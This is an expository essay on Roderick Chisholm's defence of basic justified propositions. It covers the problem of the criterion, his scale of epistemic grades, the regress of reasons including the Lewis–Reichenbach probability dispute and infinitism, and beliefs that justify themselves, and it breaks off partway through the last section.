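# Chisholm on self-evident beliefs and the case for basic justified propositions

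## Chisholm's question and his terms

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and the reasons people have for their beliefs. Philosophers have long disputed whether every reasonable belief depends on other reasonable beliefs, or whether some beliefs are reasonable without that support and provide support for the rest. Roderick Chisholm (1916–1999), an American philosopher who spent almost his whole career at Brown University, was the leading defender of the second view in the decades after the Second World War. He revised his account and its vocabulary over forty years, so his terms need explaining before his arguments.

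People can ask what justifies them in holding any of their beliefs, and the dispute grows out of this question. Suppose a woman believes that there is a clock on the mantelpiece in the next room. In *The Myth of the Given*, Chisholm (1964) gave the expected justification, that she saw it there this morning and no one would have taken it away. But that reply brings in two more beliefs, and the same question applies to each. Perhaps she is justified in thinking that she saw the clock this morning because she seems to remember seeing it. If she is then asked what justifies her in thinking that she seems to remember, it is hard to see what she could offer except that she does seem to remember.

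Chisholm wanted to know what the woman already has, sitting where she is, that makes her belief in the clock reasonable. Someone can ask these questions without doubting that the clock is there. Chisholm complained that philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein mistook them for challenges, and that John Dewey and his allies mistook them for requests to go and check. He also did not suppose that the woman went through any of this in her head before she believed in the clock.

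A *belief* is the attitude of taking something to be true, and a *proposition* is the thing taken to be true, in this case that there is a clock on the mantelpiece. *Justification* is what makes a belief reasonable for a person, given what that person has to go on. A justified belief can be false, and a lucky guess can be true without justification. *Inferential justification* is justification that a belief gets from other justified beliefs, as the belief about the clock gets it from beliefs about this morning and the habits of the household. A *basic proposition* is one that a person is justified in believing, where the justification does not come from other justified beliefs. Alston (1980), in *Some Remarks on Chisholm's Epistemology*, called such propositions "immediately justified" and remarked that any of them can end a chain of "what justifies that?" questions.

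*Foundationalism* is the view that there are basic propositions and that all other justified beliefs depend at least partly on them. A *coherentist* holds that there are no basic propositions and that beliefs are justified by how they fit together. *Fallibilism* is the view that a belief can be justified, or even amount to knowledge, although the believer's grounds leave room for error. Its strong form holds that no belief is immune to error. Many foundationalists are also fallibilists. A *modest* foundationalist thinks that even basic beliefs may be mistaken and may lose their justification.

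### Chisholm and his books

Chisholm was born in North Attleboro, Massachusetts, and studied at Brown. He earned his doctorate in 1942 at Harvard, where he worked mainly with C. I. Lewis, who held that knowledge rests on sense experience. After serving in the Army during the war, mostly as a psychological tester, and teaching briefly in Pennsylvania, he returned to Brown and stayed there. He directed about 59 doctoral dissertations, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick Chisholm*.

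Three of Chisholm's works matter most here. *Perceiving* (1957) contains his first full account of how we know about the things we see and touch. "The Myth of the Given" (1964) is a chapter in a volume on American philosophy. He wrote it when philosophers of very different schools thought they had disposed of "the given", the older name for what experience supplies to knowledge before any inference. He published the textbook *Theory of Knowledge* in 1966 and rewrote it in 1977 and again in 1989. In *Rodericka M. Chisholma Theory of Knowledge nareszcie po polsku*, a review of the Polish translation, Dębowski (1994) notes that by 1989 the book had lost a chapter on truth, gained one on current disputes, and grown from seven chapters to ten.

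Chisholm worked the same way in his seminar. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick M. Chisholm*, he would present a set of definitions, let students and colleagues attack them, and come back the next week with a new set. In the *Philosophical Lexicon*, a dictionary of jokes on philosophers' names, "to chisholm" means to keep making small alterations to a definition.

### Where to begin: the problem of the criterion

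Through all these revisions Chisholm kept one assumption, that we know, more or less, what we think we know on careful reflection. He did not try to prove it, and he did not think he could refute a sceptic who rejected it. He thought epistemology should assume that we have justification and find out what it consists in. He compared this with Aristotle's work on logic. Aristotle took certain forms of argument to be invalid, asked what was wrong with them, and used such cases to find the rules of logic.

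Chisholm started this way because of an old puzzle, the *problem of the criterion*. He found it in the work of two Catholic philosophers, Cardinal Mercier and his student P. Coffey, and philosophers discuss it today mainly because of him, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion*. Montaigne had stated it in the sixteenth century. To tell true appearances from false ones, we need a procedure. To know that the procedure is good, we have to know that it separates the true from the false. But we cannot know that unless we already know which appearances are true.

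Chisholm (1982), in *The Problem of the Criterion*, explained the circle with a comparison that he took from Descartes. Someone who wants to sort a pile of apples can do it, because we already know how good apples look and taste. Someone who wants to sort beliefs into genuine knowledge and the rest has no such test in hand, and has to ask two questions:

- (A) What do we know?
- (B) How are we to decide whether we know?

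An answer to (A) would help us answer (B), since we could examine the good cases and see what they have in common, and an answer to (B) would give us a test to apply in answering (A). The difficulty is getting either answer first, and the sceptic concludes that we can answer neither question. Chisholm called philosophers who begin with an answer to (B) "methodists". His example was John Locke, who held that a belief is good only if it bears the right relation to the believer's sensations. "Particularists" begin with an answer to (A). They include Thomas Reid, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, and G. E. Moore, who held up a hand and said that we should reject any theory on which he could not know it was a hand.

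Chisholm sided with Reid and Moore. He thought methodists start from a sweeping generalisation and can give no reason for choosing that one over another. He also objected that Locke's version, as David Hume developed it, rejected genuine knowledge along with error, since it left people knowing only that certain sensations were now occurring, and nothing about trees or houses. But Chisholm admitted that he had not escaped the circle. Answering either question requires an answer to the other, so anyone who wants to begin must take something for granted. As he put it, "we can deal with the problem only by begging the question." He added that the sceptic's position has no more to recommend it than the other two, and that his own is supported by the fact that we do know many things.

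In his later work, Chisholm therefore tests his *epistemic principles* against particular cases. These principles are rules that state when a belief has a certain grade of justification. If a rule implies that nobody knows there is a hand in front of them, he drops the rule.

### The scale of justification

To state such rules, Chisholm needed names for the grades. He defined them all using one undefined relation, "more reasonable than", which holds between attitudes a person might take at a given time. A person considering a proposition can take one of three attitudes: accept it, deny it (accept its negation), or withhold, which is doing neither. For the proposition that God exists, these are the attitudes of the theist, the atheist and the agnostic.

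Chisholm did not define the relation, but in the 1977 edition he explained it by saying that every person is subject to a purely intellectual requirement to try their best to accept each proposition they consider if and only if it is true. One attitude is more reasonable than another for a person if, in their situation, taking it would better meet this requirement. Someone who withheld judgment on everything would never believe a falsehood, but would fall short by missing every truth. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with betting, where the aim is to win many bets and also to lose few.

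Chisholm later changed this explanation. Plantinga, in *Classical Chisholmian Internalism*, quotes a version from 1982 in which the aim is the largest possible set of logically independent beliefs such that the true ones outnumber the false. Later still, as Plantinga, in *Post-Classical Chisholmian Internalism*, describes, Chisholm stopped explaining reasonableness by duty altogether, and explained it by the intrinsic value of holding a belief together with one's other conscious states. The definitions of the grades use only the relation itself, so a reader can follow them without choosing among these accounts. Here they are as they stand in 1977, from the lowest grade to the highest, for a proposition *h* and a person S:

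| Grade | *h* has this grade for S when |
|---|---|
| Some presumption in its favor | accepting *h* is more reasonable for S than accepting not-*h* |
| Acceptable | withholding *h* is not more reasonable for S than accepting *h* |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | accepting *h* is more reasonable for S than withholding *h* |
| Evident | *h* is beyond reasonable doubt for S, and any proposition that is more reasonable for S to accept than *h* is certain for S |
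| Certain | *h* is beyond reasonable doubt for S, and no proposition is more reasonable for S to accept than *h* |

Chisholm's example of the lowest grade is the proposition that the Pope will be in Rome on October 5 five years from now. Believing this is more reasonable than believing the opposite, because popes spend most of their days in Rome. But withholding judgment is more reasonable still, because a lot can happen in five years, so the proposition is not even acceptable.

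The next grade is the acceptable. If something looks red in a doubtful light, believing that it is red and withholding belief may be equally reasonable. The proposition is then acceptable but not beyond reasonable doubt. For someone who saw the President in Washington yesterday and knows that Presidents are usually there, the proposition that the President is there today is beyond reasonable doubt. The belief still falls short of knowledge, and Chisholm uses "evident" for the higher standing that knowledge requires.

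Each grade implies all the lower ones. If a proposition is certain, nothing is more reasonable to accept, so the second half of the definition of "evident" holds trivially. Whatever is evident is beyond reasonable doubt by definition. If accepting a proposition is more reasonable than withholding it, then withholding it cannot be more reasonable than accepting it, so what is beyond reasonable doubt is acceptable. The last step, from acceptable to having some presumption in its favor, depends on a principle Chisholm states separately, that if withholding a proposition is not more reasonable than accepting it, then accepting it is more reasonable than denying it. Applied to the existence of God, this means that anyone who would do no better as an agnostic than as a theist would do worse as an atheist than as a theist.

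"Evident" is the grade required for knowledge. In 1977 Chisholm says that a person knows a proposition when it is true, the person accepts it, and it is evident to that person. He then tightens the last condition to deal with the cases Edmund Gettier made famous in 1963, in which a justified belief is true by luck. Truth is a separate condition because an evident proposition can be false. If I look out of the window and know that there is a tree outside, the proposition that there is a tree is evident to me. The proposition that I seem to see a tree is even more reasonable for me to accept, and is certain.

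"Certain" here is a grade of justification and does not depend on how confident anyone feels. Unlike Descartes, Chisholm did not make certainty the standard for knowledge, because he thought that people would then, by definition, know very little about the world. In his lecture on the criterion, he gave two examples of what is certain: that there seemed to be many people present, and that 7 and 5 are 12.

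*Inadequacies of Chisholm's Definitions of the Evident*, by Dascal and Amir, traces how Chisholm's use of the word "evident" changed between editions. In 1966 it named the top grade and had the definition that "certain" has in 1977. In 1977 it named the middle grade, and in 1979 he redefined it in terms of what a person's other acceptable propositions tend to confirm. By 1989 the scale had thirteen steps. Six positive grades run from "probable" up to "certain", with a new grade, "obvious", between "evident" and "certain". Six negative grades mirror them, and the midpoint is for propositions that are no more reasonable to accept than to deny.

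### Two kinds of self-evident truth

The two examples of certainty from the lecture are of very different kinds. That there seem to be many people here is a truth about the speaker's own state of mind, and it might easily have been otherwise. That 7 and 5 are 12 is a necessary truth, and a person needs only to understand it to see that it is so. People call both sorts "self-evident". Chisholm distinguished them with a pair of phrases from Leibniz, "first truths of fact" and "first truths of reason", and held that both are certain and that neither owes its justification to anything else we believe. Foley (2005), in *Chisholm, Roderick (1916–1999)*, accordingly counts both as basic propositions. Chisholm's own words for them changed:

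| Kind of truth | Chisholm's word | Where |
|---|---|---|
| About one's own present state of mind | self-justifying | "The Myth of the Given" (1964) |
| | directly evident | *Theory of Knowledge* (1966) |
| | self-presenting | *Theory of Knowledge* (1977) |
| | self-presenting, said of the state itself | *The Problem of the Criterion* (1982) |
| | self-presenting, said of a property that the person has | *Theory of Knowledge* (1989) |
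| Of reason | axiomatic for a person | *The Problem of the Criterion* (1982) |
| | an axiom; axiomatic for whoever accepts it | *Theory of Knowledge* (1989) |

Chisholm shifted from propositions to properties as he came to doubt that there are special first-person propositions, one set for each of us, which we express with the word "I". According to Dascal and Amir, he said in *The Directly Evident* (1979) that his earlier theory had mistakenly presupposed such propositions.

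"Directly evident" is the phrase most likely to mislead. In 1966 Chisholm uses it as he uses "self-presenting" for propositions in 1977. The 1977 edition uses it slightly more widely, to include some propositions that a person cannot help accepting along with a self-presenting one, as "I exist" goes along with "I am thinking". Alston found that Chisholm had also carried over whole passages from 1966 unaltered, so the 1977 book uses the phrase in both senses.

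## "There lies a key": must justification come to a stop?

In 1936 Rudolf Carnap proposed a short way to deal with the question of what knowledge rests on. Carnap was a leading logical empiricist, one of a group of philosophers, many from Vienna, who wanted philosophy to follow the methods of logic and science. He held that a person tests a statement by comparing it with observation and with statements already accepted. One of his simple rules for the comparison with observation was that someone who sees a key may accept the statement "there lies a key".

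Chisholm asked whether such a rule puts an end to questions about justification. Suppose a man says, "There lies a key," and a friend asks what justifies him in thinking so. He answers that he sees it. The friend cannot sensibly ask what justifies him in seeing it, because seeing is not a claim. But the friend can ask what justifies him in thinking that what he sees is a key. He might reply that it is shaped like a key, that it is in the lock, and that he remembers that a key is usually there. The friend can then ask what justifies each of these three claims.

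A person can also see a key without being justified in saying so, because someone may have disguised it so well that he doesn't recognise it. Similarly, people who meet Mr. Jones, a thief whom nobody suspects, see a thief, but none of them is justified in saying "there is a thief".

Each answer in the exchange has two parts. The man says that the thing is shaped like a key and is in the lock, and he assumes that if so, it is a key. The friend usually questions the first part next and leaves the second unexamined.

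### Chisholm's list of options

Ancient sceptics used questions like these. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017), in *Fading Foundations*, trace them to Agrippa, a Greek philosopher of about the first century, whose arguments survive in the writings of Sextus Empiricus. According to Agrippa, someone who claims to know something can give reasons for reasons without end, stop at something taken for granted, or reason in a circle. Sextus thought that all three fail and that we should suspend judgement.

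Chisholm's list is longer, because he added the option of refusing the question and found four different ways of stopping:

- The questions rest on a false assumption, and nobody should ask them.
- Every claim needs support from another claim that it does not itself support, so the process of justifying goes on without end.
- One claim needs support from a second, and the second needs support from the first, so the process is circular.
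- The process stops at some particular claim, and then (a) something that is not a claim, such as an experience, justifies it, or (b) it has no justification, or (c) it justifies itself, or (d) it is neither justified nor unjustified.

Chisholm's list omits the sceptic's conclusion that nothing justifies any of our claims, because he assumed from the start that it is false.

He thought that earlier foundationalists were partly to blame for the popularity of the first option. Descartes, Bertrand Russell and Edmund Husserl had asked whether doubtful statements rest on statements that are certain and incorrigible (beyond correction). In its ordinary sense, that question wrongly assumes that statements about things like the clock on the mantelpiece or the key in the lock are doubtful. The Wittgensteinians were therefore right that people usually have no ground for challenging the man's claim,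 but the friend is not challenging it. Checking further, as Dewey wanted, does not answer the friend either. Turning the key in the lock could give the man better evidence, but it would not show him what justified his belief before he turned it.

Chisholm dealt with circular justification briefly, mostly by discussing the related coherence theory of truth. On that theory, a statement is true if it belongs to the right system of statements that fit together. Brand Blanshard, an American idealist, required a system that includes everything real and possible. In 1935 Carl Hempel, a logical empiricist, described a version on which the right system is the one actually adopted by mankind, especially by the scientists of our culture. Chisholm replied that a theory of truth is not a theory of justification. If the man with the key accepts Blanshard's theory, his friend can still ask what justifies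 him in thinking that "there lies a key" belongs to the all-inclusive system, and he faces the same options again.

This is a good reply to anyone who offers the theory of truth as an answer. It does not affect a coherentist who says that the man's beliefs about the key, its shape and the lock justify one another, and the chapter has no separate argument against that view. Later coherentists developed the view in detail, and it is the rival that Chisholm's list does least to rule out.

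### Four ways of stopping

Carnap's rule is an example of (a), because the man stops at "there lies a key" and an experience justifies that claim. Chisholm objected that "I observe that this is a key" is also a claim, and that the man can say what justifies it. He concluded that anyone who stops at experience will soon have to say that the claim reporting the experience has no justification, which is (b).

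A foundationalist can resist this step. The man can give further reasons for thinking that he sees a key, but his belief need not have depended on them. A small child with no opinions about her own eyesight can still reasonably believe that there is a key in the door. Foundationalists now commonly allow for this. In *A Note Concerning Infinite Regresses of Deferred Justification*, for instance, a basic belief is one that either justifies itself or gets its justification from something that is not a belief. The disguised key does show that Carnap's rule is too loose as worded, because the man has to see the key in a way that lets him recognise it.

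Hempel chose (b) in 1952. He said that experiences cause people to accept statements such as "there lies a key", but that within a system of knowledge these statements work like postulates for which nobody offers grounds. Karl Popper had reached a similar position in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934). His "basic statements", which differ from the foundationalist's basic propositions, report that an observable event is happening at a particular place and time, and scientists test their theories against them. Popper held that scientists accept a basic statement by decision, much as a jury agrees on a verdict. Experience may prompt the decision, but in his view it cannot justify the statement. Scientists can always test a basic statement further by deriving others from it. They stop when they reach statements that they all find easy to check, though they may reopen any stopping place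 later.

Chisholm does not discuss Popper in this chapter, but one of his objections to Reichenbach also applies to Popper. Knowing that there is a key differs from merely guessing it. That difference is hard to explain if the man only decides to accept "there lies a key", because he could equally have decided that there lies a spoon. Popper would have accepted part of this, since he thought that science consists of conjectures that have survived testing and does not need justified statements. But that abandons the question about justification without answering it.

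Hempel came closer to Chisholm when he answered his critics, including Chisholm. Hempel admitted that "postulate" was a misleading word, since people do not make these statements arbitrarily. But he added that to describe the evidence for one of them "would simply mean to repeat the experiential statement itself." Chisholm took this as the mark of a proper stopping place. He described such a statement as justifying itself, which is (c). He thought that a philosopher who prefers (d), and calls the statement neither justified nor unjustified, is saying the same thing in other words.

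On Chisholm's account, the man with the key can reach statements of this kind, such as "I think that I see a key" and "I think I remember that a key is usually here". "I see a key" is not one of them, since the friend's question about it has an answer.

### Lewis against Reichenbach

The remaining option is for justification to go on without end. Chisholm knew this view from the work of Hans Reichenbach, who led a Berlin group of philosophers, mathematicians and scientists. Reichenbach's opponent was Chisholm's teacher C. I. Lewis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Clarence Irving Lewis* calls him perhaps the most important American academic philosopher active in the 1930s and 1940s.

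Lewis held, in *Mind and the World-Order* (1929), that all our knowledge of nature is only probable. But he thought that calling something probable means that it is probable given some evidence, as rain is probable given dark clouds. If that evidence is itself only probable, it needs evidence too, and Lewis concluded that the series must end in something certain, which he found in sense experience. Atkinson and Peijnenburg quote his summary from 1946: "If anything is to be probable, then something must be certain."

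Reichenbach wrote to Lewis in July 1930 to object, and they argued about it for more than twenty years. For Reichenbach, knowledge was an elastic net of probabilities floating in open space, with no fixed point. But if each probability depends on another, nobody seems able to calculate any of them. His solution was the *posit*, a statement that a person adopts provisionally to have something to calculate with. A posit is *blind* if the person knows nothing about how likely it is to be right, and becomes *appraised* once some evidence bears on it.

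Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2008), in *Reichenbach's Posits Reposited*, point out that Reichenbach used posits for two purposes. One was to estimate how often something happens in the long run from how often it has happened so far. Critics objected that any finite run of results is compatible with any long-run frequency, and even Reichenbach's student Wesley Salmon eventually gave up defending the method. The other purpose was to cut off a long chain of reasons. A person guesses the probability of some distant claim in the chain and works out the rest from there.

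Chisholm objected to the second use. Starting from the difference between knowledge and a lucky guess, he said that any argument that implies knowledge is a system of "blind posits" must have a false premise. As he reconstructed it, Reichenbach's argument combines two ideas. The first is that to justify accepting a statement, a person must show that it is probable. The second is that showing this means showing that something holds with a certain frequency. But the claim about frequency is also a statement, so the person must show that it is probable too, and so on without end. Chisholm rejected the first idea, though he admitted that Reichenbach never states it outright. He said there were good reasons to reject it but did not list them. The example of the man with the key provides one, since his belief looks perfectly reasonable although he has shown nothing about frequencies.

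The dispute was sharpest in December 1951, when Lewis, Reichenbach and Nelson Goodman read papers on "the given" to the American Philosophical Association at Bryn Mawr. *The Philosophical Review* published them in 1952. Reichenbach called the demand for certainty a remnant of rationalism. Lewis answered that Reichenbach seemed to think probabilities could hold one another up if enough of them leaned together, and that "unless some of them can stand up alone, they will all fall flat."

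Lewis used arithmetic to argue that justification must end in something certain. He multiplied the probabilities along a chain of claims. If each claim has probability 0.99 given the next, the product is about 0.37 after 100 links, below 0.01 after 500, and zero in an endless chain. So if nothing in the chain is certain, the claim at the front has no probability at all, which is absurd.

Reichenbach pointed out at Bryn Mawr that Lewis's arithmetic was wrong. Lewis had counted only the cases in which the supporting claim is true, but a claim may be true even if the one supporting it is false. Russell had made the same mistake in 1948 and acknowledged it when Reichenbach wrote to him. Lewis doubted that the correction would help and asked for a proof that an endless series of this sort could give anything but zero. Reichenbach had not given one when he died in April 1953.

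James Van Cleve (1977) and Richard Legum (1980) later sided with Lewis. Van Cleve argued that the endless calculation is vicious even with the missing cases put back, because a person would have to complete it before having any probability at all. He also noticed that Lewis's slogan could mean either that the last piece of evidence has to be certain or that the probability of the conclusion given the evidence has to be certain. Atkinson and Peijnenburg hold that these two readings are equivalent.

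### An endless chain worked out

Atkinson and Peijnenburg took up Lewis's challenge with an example about bacteria. A bacterium has only one parent. Suppose laboratory tests have shown that a bacterium has a certain trait with probability 0.99 if its mother had the trait, and with probability 0.04 if its mother lacked it. Let A₀ be the claim that a particular bacterium, Barbara, has the trait, A₁ the claim that her mother had it, A₂ the claim that her grandmother had it, and so on without end. Each claim supports the one before it.

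The probability of A₀ has two parts, one for the case in which A₁ is true and one for the case in which A₁ is false:

P(A₀) = 0.99 × P(A₁) + 0.04 × (1 − P(A₁)) = 0.04 + 0.95 × P(A₁)

Lewis left out the part with 0.04. The probability of A₁ is still unknown, but it depends on A₂ in exactly the same way, so we can put the corresponding expression in its place:

P(A₀) = 0.04 + 0.04 × 0.95 + 0.95² × P(A₂)

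After *n* such steps the result is:

P(A₀) = 0.04 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ⁻¹) + 0.95ⁿ × P(Aₙ)

Only the last term contains an unknown probability, and the factor in front of it shrinks towards zero as the chain gets longer, so in an endless chain the term disappears. The sum in brackets approaches 1/(1 − 0.95), which is 20, so the probability of A₀ is 0.04 × 20, or 0.8. None of the claims about Barbara and her ancestors is certain.

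Two effects balance at 0.8. Suppose that 80 per cent of mothers have the trait. One in a hundred of their daughters loses it, which is 0.8 per cent of all daughters. Four in a hundred daughters of the other 20 per cent gain it, which is also 0.8 per cent of all daughters. The proportion therefore stays the same from one generation to the next. If it starts higher or lower, it drifts towards 80 per cent.

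The same thing happens in finite chains. The table gives the probability of A₀ when there is a last claim in the chain, for three different probabilities of that claim:

| Claims between A₀ and the last claim | Last claim certainly false | Last claim has probability 0.7 | Last claim certainly true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.078 | 0.710 | 0.981 |
| 10 | 0.345 | 0.743 | 0.914 |
| 25 | 0.589 | 0.774 | 0.853 |
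| 100 | 0.796 | 0.799 | 0.801 |
| Endless | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

In a short chain almost everything depends on the last claim, but when a hundred claims lie between the first and the last, it makes hardly any difference whether the last one is true. Atkinson and Peijnenburg call this "fading foundations".

Van Cleve's objection fails against this example because the sum has a definite value that can be found without adding infinitely many terms. Reichenbach also does not need blind posits here, because an endless chain has no last claim to guess at, and in a long finite chain a wrong guess makes almost no difference.

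The result has limits. If the links approach logical entailment quickly enough, the last claim never loses its influence on the first. Atkinson and Peijnenburg give an example in which the probability of the first claim approaches 3/8 plus half the probability of the last claim as the chain grows. If each claim strictly entails the one before it, an endless chain leaves the probability of the first claim undetermined. *The Consistency of Probabilistic Regresses* (2010) also raised the worry that infinitely many probabilities of this kind might be inconsistent. Atkinson and Peijnenburg credit Frederik Herzberg with proving in 2013 that they can be consistent.

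Lewis's argument is therefore unsound, and an endless chain of probabilities does not force the first claim's probability down to zero. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2005), in *Probability without certainty*, give a shorter reason. If a claim has some chance of being true whether the next one is true or false, then it has some chance of being true. In the example, its probability can never fall below 0.04, whatever is true further back in the chain.

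But the calculation started from the figures 0.99 and 0.04, and a person with no reason to accept those figures has no reason to accept 0.8. The figures are unexamined assumptions, like the man's assumption that if a thing has that shape and is in the lock, then it is a key. Chisholm had already written that by the time the questioning reaches a stopping place, the person has made such an assumption at every step, and the original claim is justified only if those assumptions are justified too.

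Atkinson and Peijnenburg accept that the figures need support, and say that it comes from observation and experiment. They think this support separates the bacteria from a fairy tale in which mothers pass on a magical power to turn princes into frogs. They add that someone can question each figure in turn and give it its own chain of reasons. They do not object to a foundationalist who treats such figures as the contact between knowledge and the world, but they point out that, unlike traditional basic beliefs, the figures give only what to expect if something else is so. Nicholas Rescher had objected that conditional probabilities are by definition ratios of unconditional ones, so nobody can know a conditional probability without knowing the unconditional ones. Atkinson and Peijnenburg reply that Carnap and Popper, among others, treated conditional probabilities as more fundamental.

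Several critics think this leaves the regress problem unsolved. *A Note Concerning Infinite Regresses of Deferred Justification* uses a version of the same example and asks what a person who believed the conclusion would base the belief on. A scientist who calculates the answer from the two laboratory figures reasons from them in a few steps, and does not rely on an endless series of reasons. If she instead based her belief about Barbara's trait on a belief about the mother's, that belief on one about the grandmother's, and so on, she would be relying on an endless series. But each belief would still need the next one to justify it, and the mathematics does not change that. *Infinite Epistemic Regress and Internalism* likewise concludes that Peijnenburg and Atkinson fail to address the traditional regress problem. Roche (2018), in *Foundationalism with infinite regresses of probabilistic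 support*, argues that their result is compatible with foundationalism, and that foundationalists can even include such chains in their own theory.

These critics seem right about the main point. The example shows how to get a further probability from information that a person already has some justification for, but not where that justification comes from. Lewis's argument was meant to prove that something must be certain, so its failure does not count against modest foundationalists, who allow that basic beliefs may be mistaken.

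### Klein's infinitism

Atkinson and Peijnenburg credit Peter Klein with first suggesting that endless regresses of reasons are not obviously absurd. Klein, an *infinitist*, holds that a proposition is justified for a person only if an endless, non-repeating series of reasons for it is available to that person. He came to this view because he thought that circular reasoning begs the question and that any stopping place is arbitrary. His view does not depend on probabilities, but Peijnenburg's *Infinitism Regained* presents the idea that some endless chains of probabilities can be completed as a new form of infinitism.

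The obvious objection is that nobody has infinitely many beliefs. Klein replies that for a proposition to be justified for someone, an endless path of reasons must exist, but for the person's belief in it to be justified, they need to follow that path only as far as the situation requires. People stop giving reasons because they are tired, have to eat, or have satisfied whoever was asking, which does not mean that the path has ended.

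Michael Bergmann thinks this puts Klein in a dilemma. Suppose the man with the key gives three reasons and stops. If his belief in the third reason is unjustified, Klein allows unjustified beliefs to justify others, which he rejects. If it must be justified, and only another belief can justify it, then the man needs a fourth belief, a fifth, and so on without end. Nobody has all of those, so no belief would ever be justified.

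Atkinson and Peijnenburg think fading foundations suggest a way out. A belief far down the chain contributes so little to the first one that the man can neglect it, whether or not he is justified in holding it. They can also say in advance how far he must go for a given accuracy. This works if he already has some justification for the links, so it answers Bergmann's dilemma only by bringing back the question about 0.99 and 0.04.

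Critics also object that endless chains of reasons are too easy to construct. Suppose someone says that there are more than ten unicorns in Scotland because there are more than eleven, that there are more than eleven because there are more than twelve, and so on. Each claim follows logically from the next, the series never ends and nothing in it repeats, yet it gives nobody a reason to believe in unicorns. Klein can reply that these reasons are not *available* to anyone. But then whatever makes a reason available seems to be part of what justifies the belief, and a foundationalist will ask whether that depends on further reasons. It is also unclear whether anybody has claims about a bacterium's thousandth ancestor available as reasons.

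The example of the man and the key is awkward for infinitists too. When his friend asks what justifies him in saying that he thinks he sees a key, the man can only say that he does think so. Klein has to maintain that a further reason is still available to the man. Klein might suggest that people are generally right about what they think they see, but it is hard to believe that the man was unjustified until he had considered how reliable people are.

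### Proof or discovery

Anyone who treats Chisholm's list as a proof that basic propositions exist has to show that every other option fails. The Columbia University dissertation *Chisholm and the Foundation Theory of Justification* says the regress argument is the only hint of an argument he gives for basic propositions, and calls it a false dilemma. The dissertation proposes criteria of justification that need no privileged propositions. On these criteria, a person is justified in coming to accept something if their existing beliefs confirm it strongly enough to satisfy their own degree of caution, and in continuing to accept it as long as nothing else they believe tends to disconfirm it.

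On this proposal, the man may accept that there lies a key because of what he already believes about locks and about the house. He may keep those older beliefs until something counts against them, and he never has to justify all of them at once. This avoids the regress. But it also means that a person's existing beliefs are justified as long as nothing else the person believes counts against them, so someone with a large and consistent set of delusions will be justified in adding to it.

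Chisholm's case against the rival views is also uneven. His replies to the philosophers who refuse the question are convincing, and his case against stopping at an unjustified claim depends on the difference between knowing and guessing, which few people would give up. But he argues against circles only as they figure in a theory of truth, and his objection to Carnap does not rule out beliefs that experience justifies directly. Lewis's argument against endless chains, the best known, contains a mistake. A sceptic can also agree that all the rivals fail and claim that stopping at basic justified propositions fails too.

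Chisholm wrote that "we are led to" the doctrine of the given when we try to answer certain questions, which he called Socratic, about what justifies us. He did not present the argument as a proof. He thought that someone who answers these questions learns what justifies a particular claim, and also what standards they already use to decide what counts as knowledge. On this view, the evidence for basic propositions is that in the conversation about the key, as the friend keeps asking, the man arrives at statements he can support only by repeating them.

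Foundationalism claims that there are basic propositions and that all our other justified beliefs depend at least partly on them. A single good example is enough to establish the first claim, whether or not the list of options is complete. No example can establish the second, so for that claim Chisholm still needs the rivals to fail.

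## "I believe that Socrates is mortal": a belief justified by its own truth

The man with the key was left with statements such as "I think that I see a key", which he could support only by repeating them. Repeating yourself is usually a bad way to answer a question, so Chisholm had to explain why it is acceptable here. According to Fogelin (1994), in *Foundationalism*, anyone who defends a theory like Chisholm's has to find starting points that need no justification, then show that enough of our other beliefs are justified if we begin there. Chisholm's example of a starting point is a man's statement, "I believe that Socrates is mortal."

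Suppose a man believes that Socrates is mortal. If a friend asks what justifies this belief, he can answer that Socrates is a man and men die. But she could also ask what justifies him in thinking that he *has* the belief. Chisholm called this a strange question and thought that the man could only reply that he does believe it. His reasons for thinking Socrates mortal don't matter here, because even if they were terrible, he would still have the belief and could still report it.

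If a man says that there can be no life on the moon and his friend asks what justifies him, merely repeating the claim would be rude and would not answer her. He should mention some other fact, such as the lack of oxygen. C. J. Ducasse, one of Chisholm's teachers at Brown, had summed up the contrast with beliefs about one's own beliefs by saying that "the occurrence of belief is its own evidence."

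A belief is not justified by its own truth merely because the believer has no other reason to offer. A stubborn man who has run out of reasons may keep repeating that the moon is lifeless. But someone better informed could justify that claim, whereas no further information would improve the reply "I believe that Socrates is mortal." The wife of the man who gives this reply might have evidence that he believes it, because she has heard him say so. He does not need that evidence to be justified in thinking that he believes it.

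In *Theory of Knowledge*, Chisholm's example is a man who is thinking about a city he takes to be Albuquerque, and who believes that Albuquerque is in New Mexico. Chisholm words the report this way so that its truth depends only on the man's state of mind. If the man has confused Albuquerque with Santa Fe, it is doubtful whether he is thinking about Albuquerque, but he is certainly thinking about a city that he takes to be Albuquerque. For the same reason, "I think I remember" qualifies and "I remember" does not. Chisholm also accepted "I am hungry", Carnap's other example of a statement covered by a simple rule.

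Reports of hoping, wondering, loving and hating can also qualify. Chisholm warned that many statements about such attitudes do not qualify, but he did not say which. Presumably "I love her more than I did last year" fails, because it depends on memory. Chisholm also thought that some reports of how things appear, such as "this appears white", justify themselves, but these raise separate problems.

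### "Neither justified nor unjustified"

Chisholm was equally willing to call these statements neither justified nor unjustified, since he thought the difference was almost entirely verbal. By contrast, he thought there was a real difference between a Prime Mover (the original source of all motion in ancient and medieval philosophy) that moves itself and one that is neither in motion nor at rest.

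Some philosophers preferred the second description because talk of justification seemed to them to make no sense here. People who say "I believe that I believe that Johnson is a good president" usually mean that they have not quite made up their minds. It is also hard to imagine a man who is firmly convinced that Socrates is mortal but has no justification for saying that he is convinced. Chisholm saw no need to choose between the descriptions, because on either one we can use the man's statement to justify others, and the questions stop there. For example, the man might justify his view that he and his neighbour are unlikely to agree by saying that he believes that Socrates is mortal and his neighbour does not. We can mark the point where the questions stop by repeating the statement or by saying that nobody should ask for its justification.

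The second description fits Chisholm's later work badly, however. From 1966 he gave such propositions the highest grade on his scale. A proposition with no standing could not be more reasonable to accept than to withhold, so he needed to say that his highest-graded propositions are justified.

### From a formula to a definition

In 1964 Chisholm called a statement self-justifying for a person when his justification for thinking he knows it is just that it is true. In 1966 he turned this into a formula for what is directly evident. If someone asks what justifies me in counting it as evident that *a* is F, the answer "is simply the fact that *a* is F."

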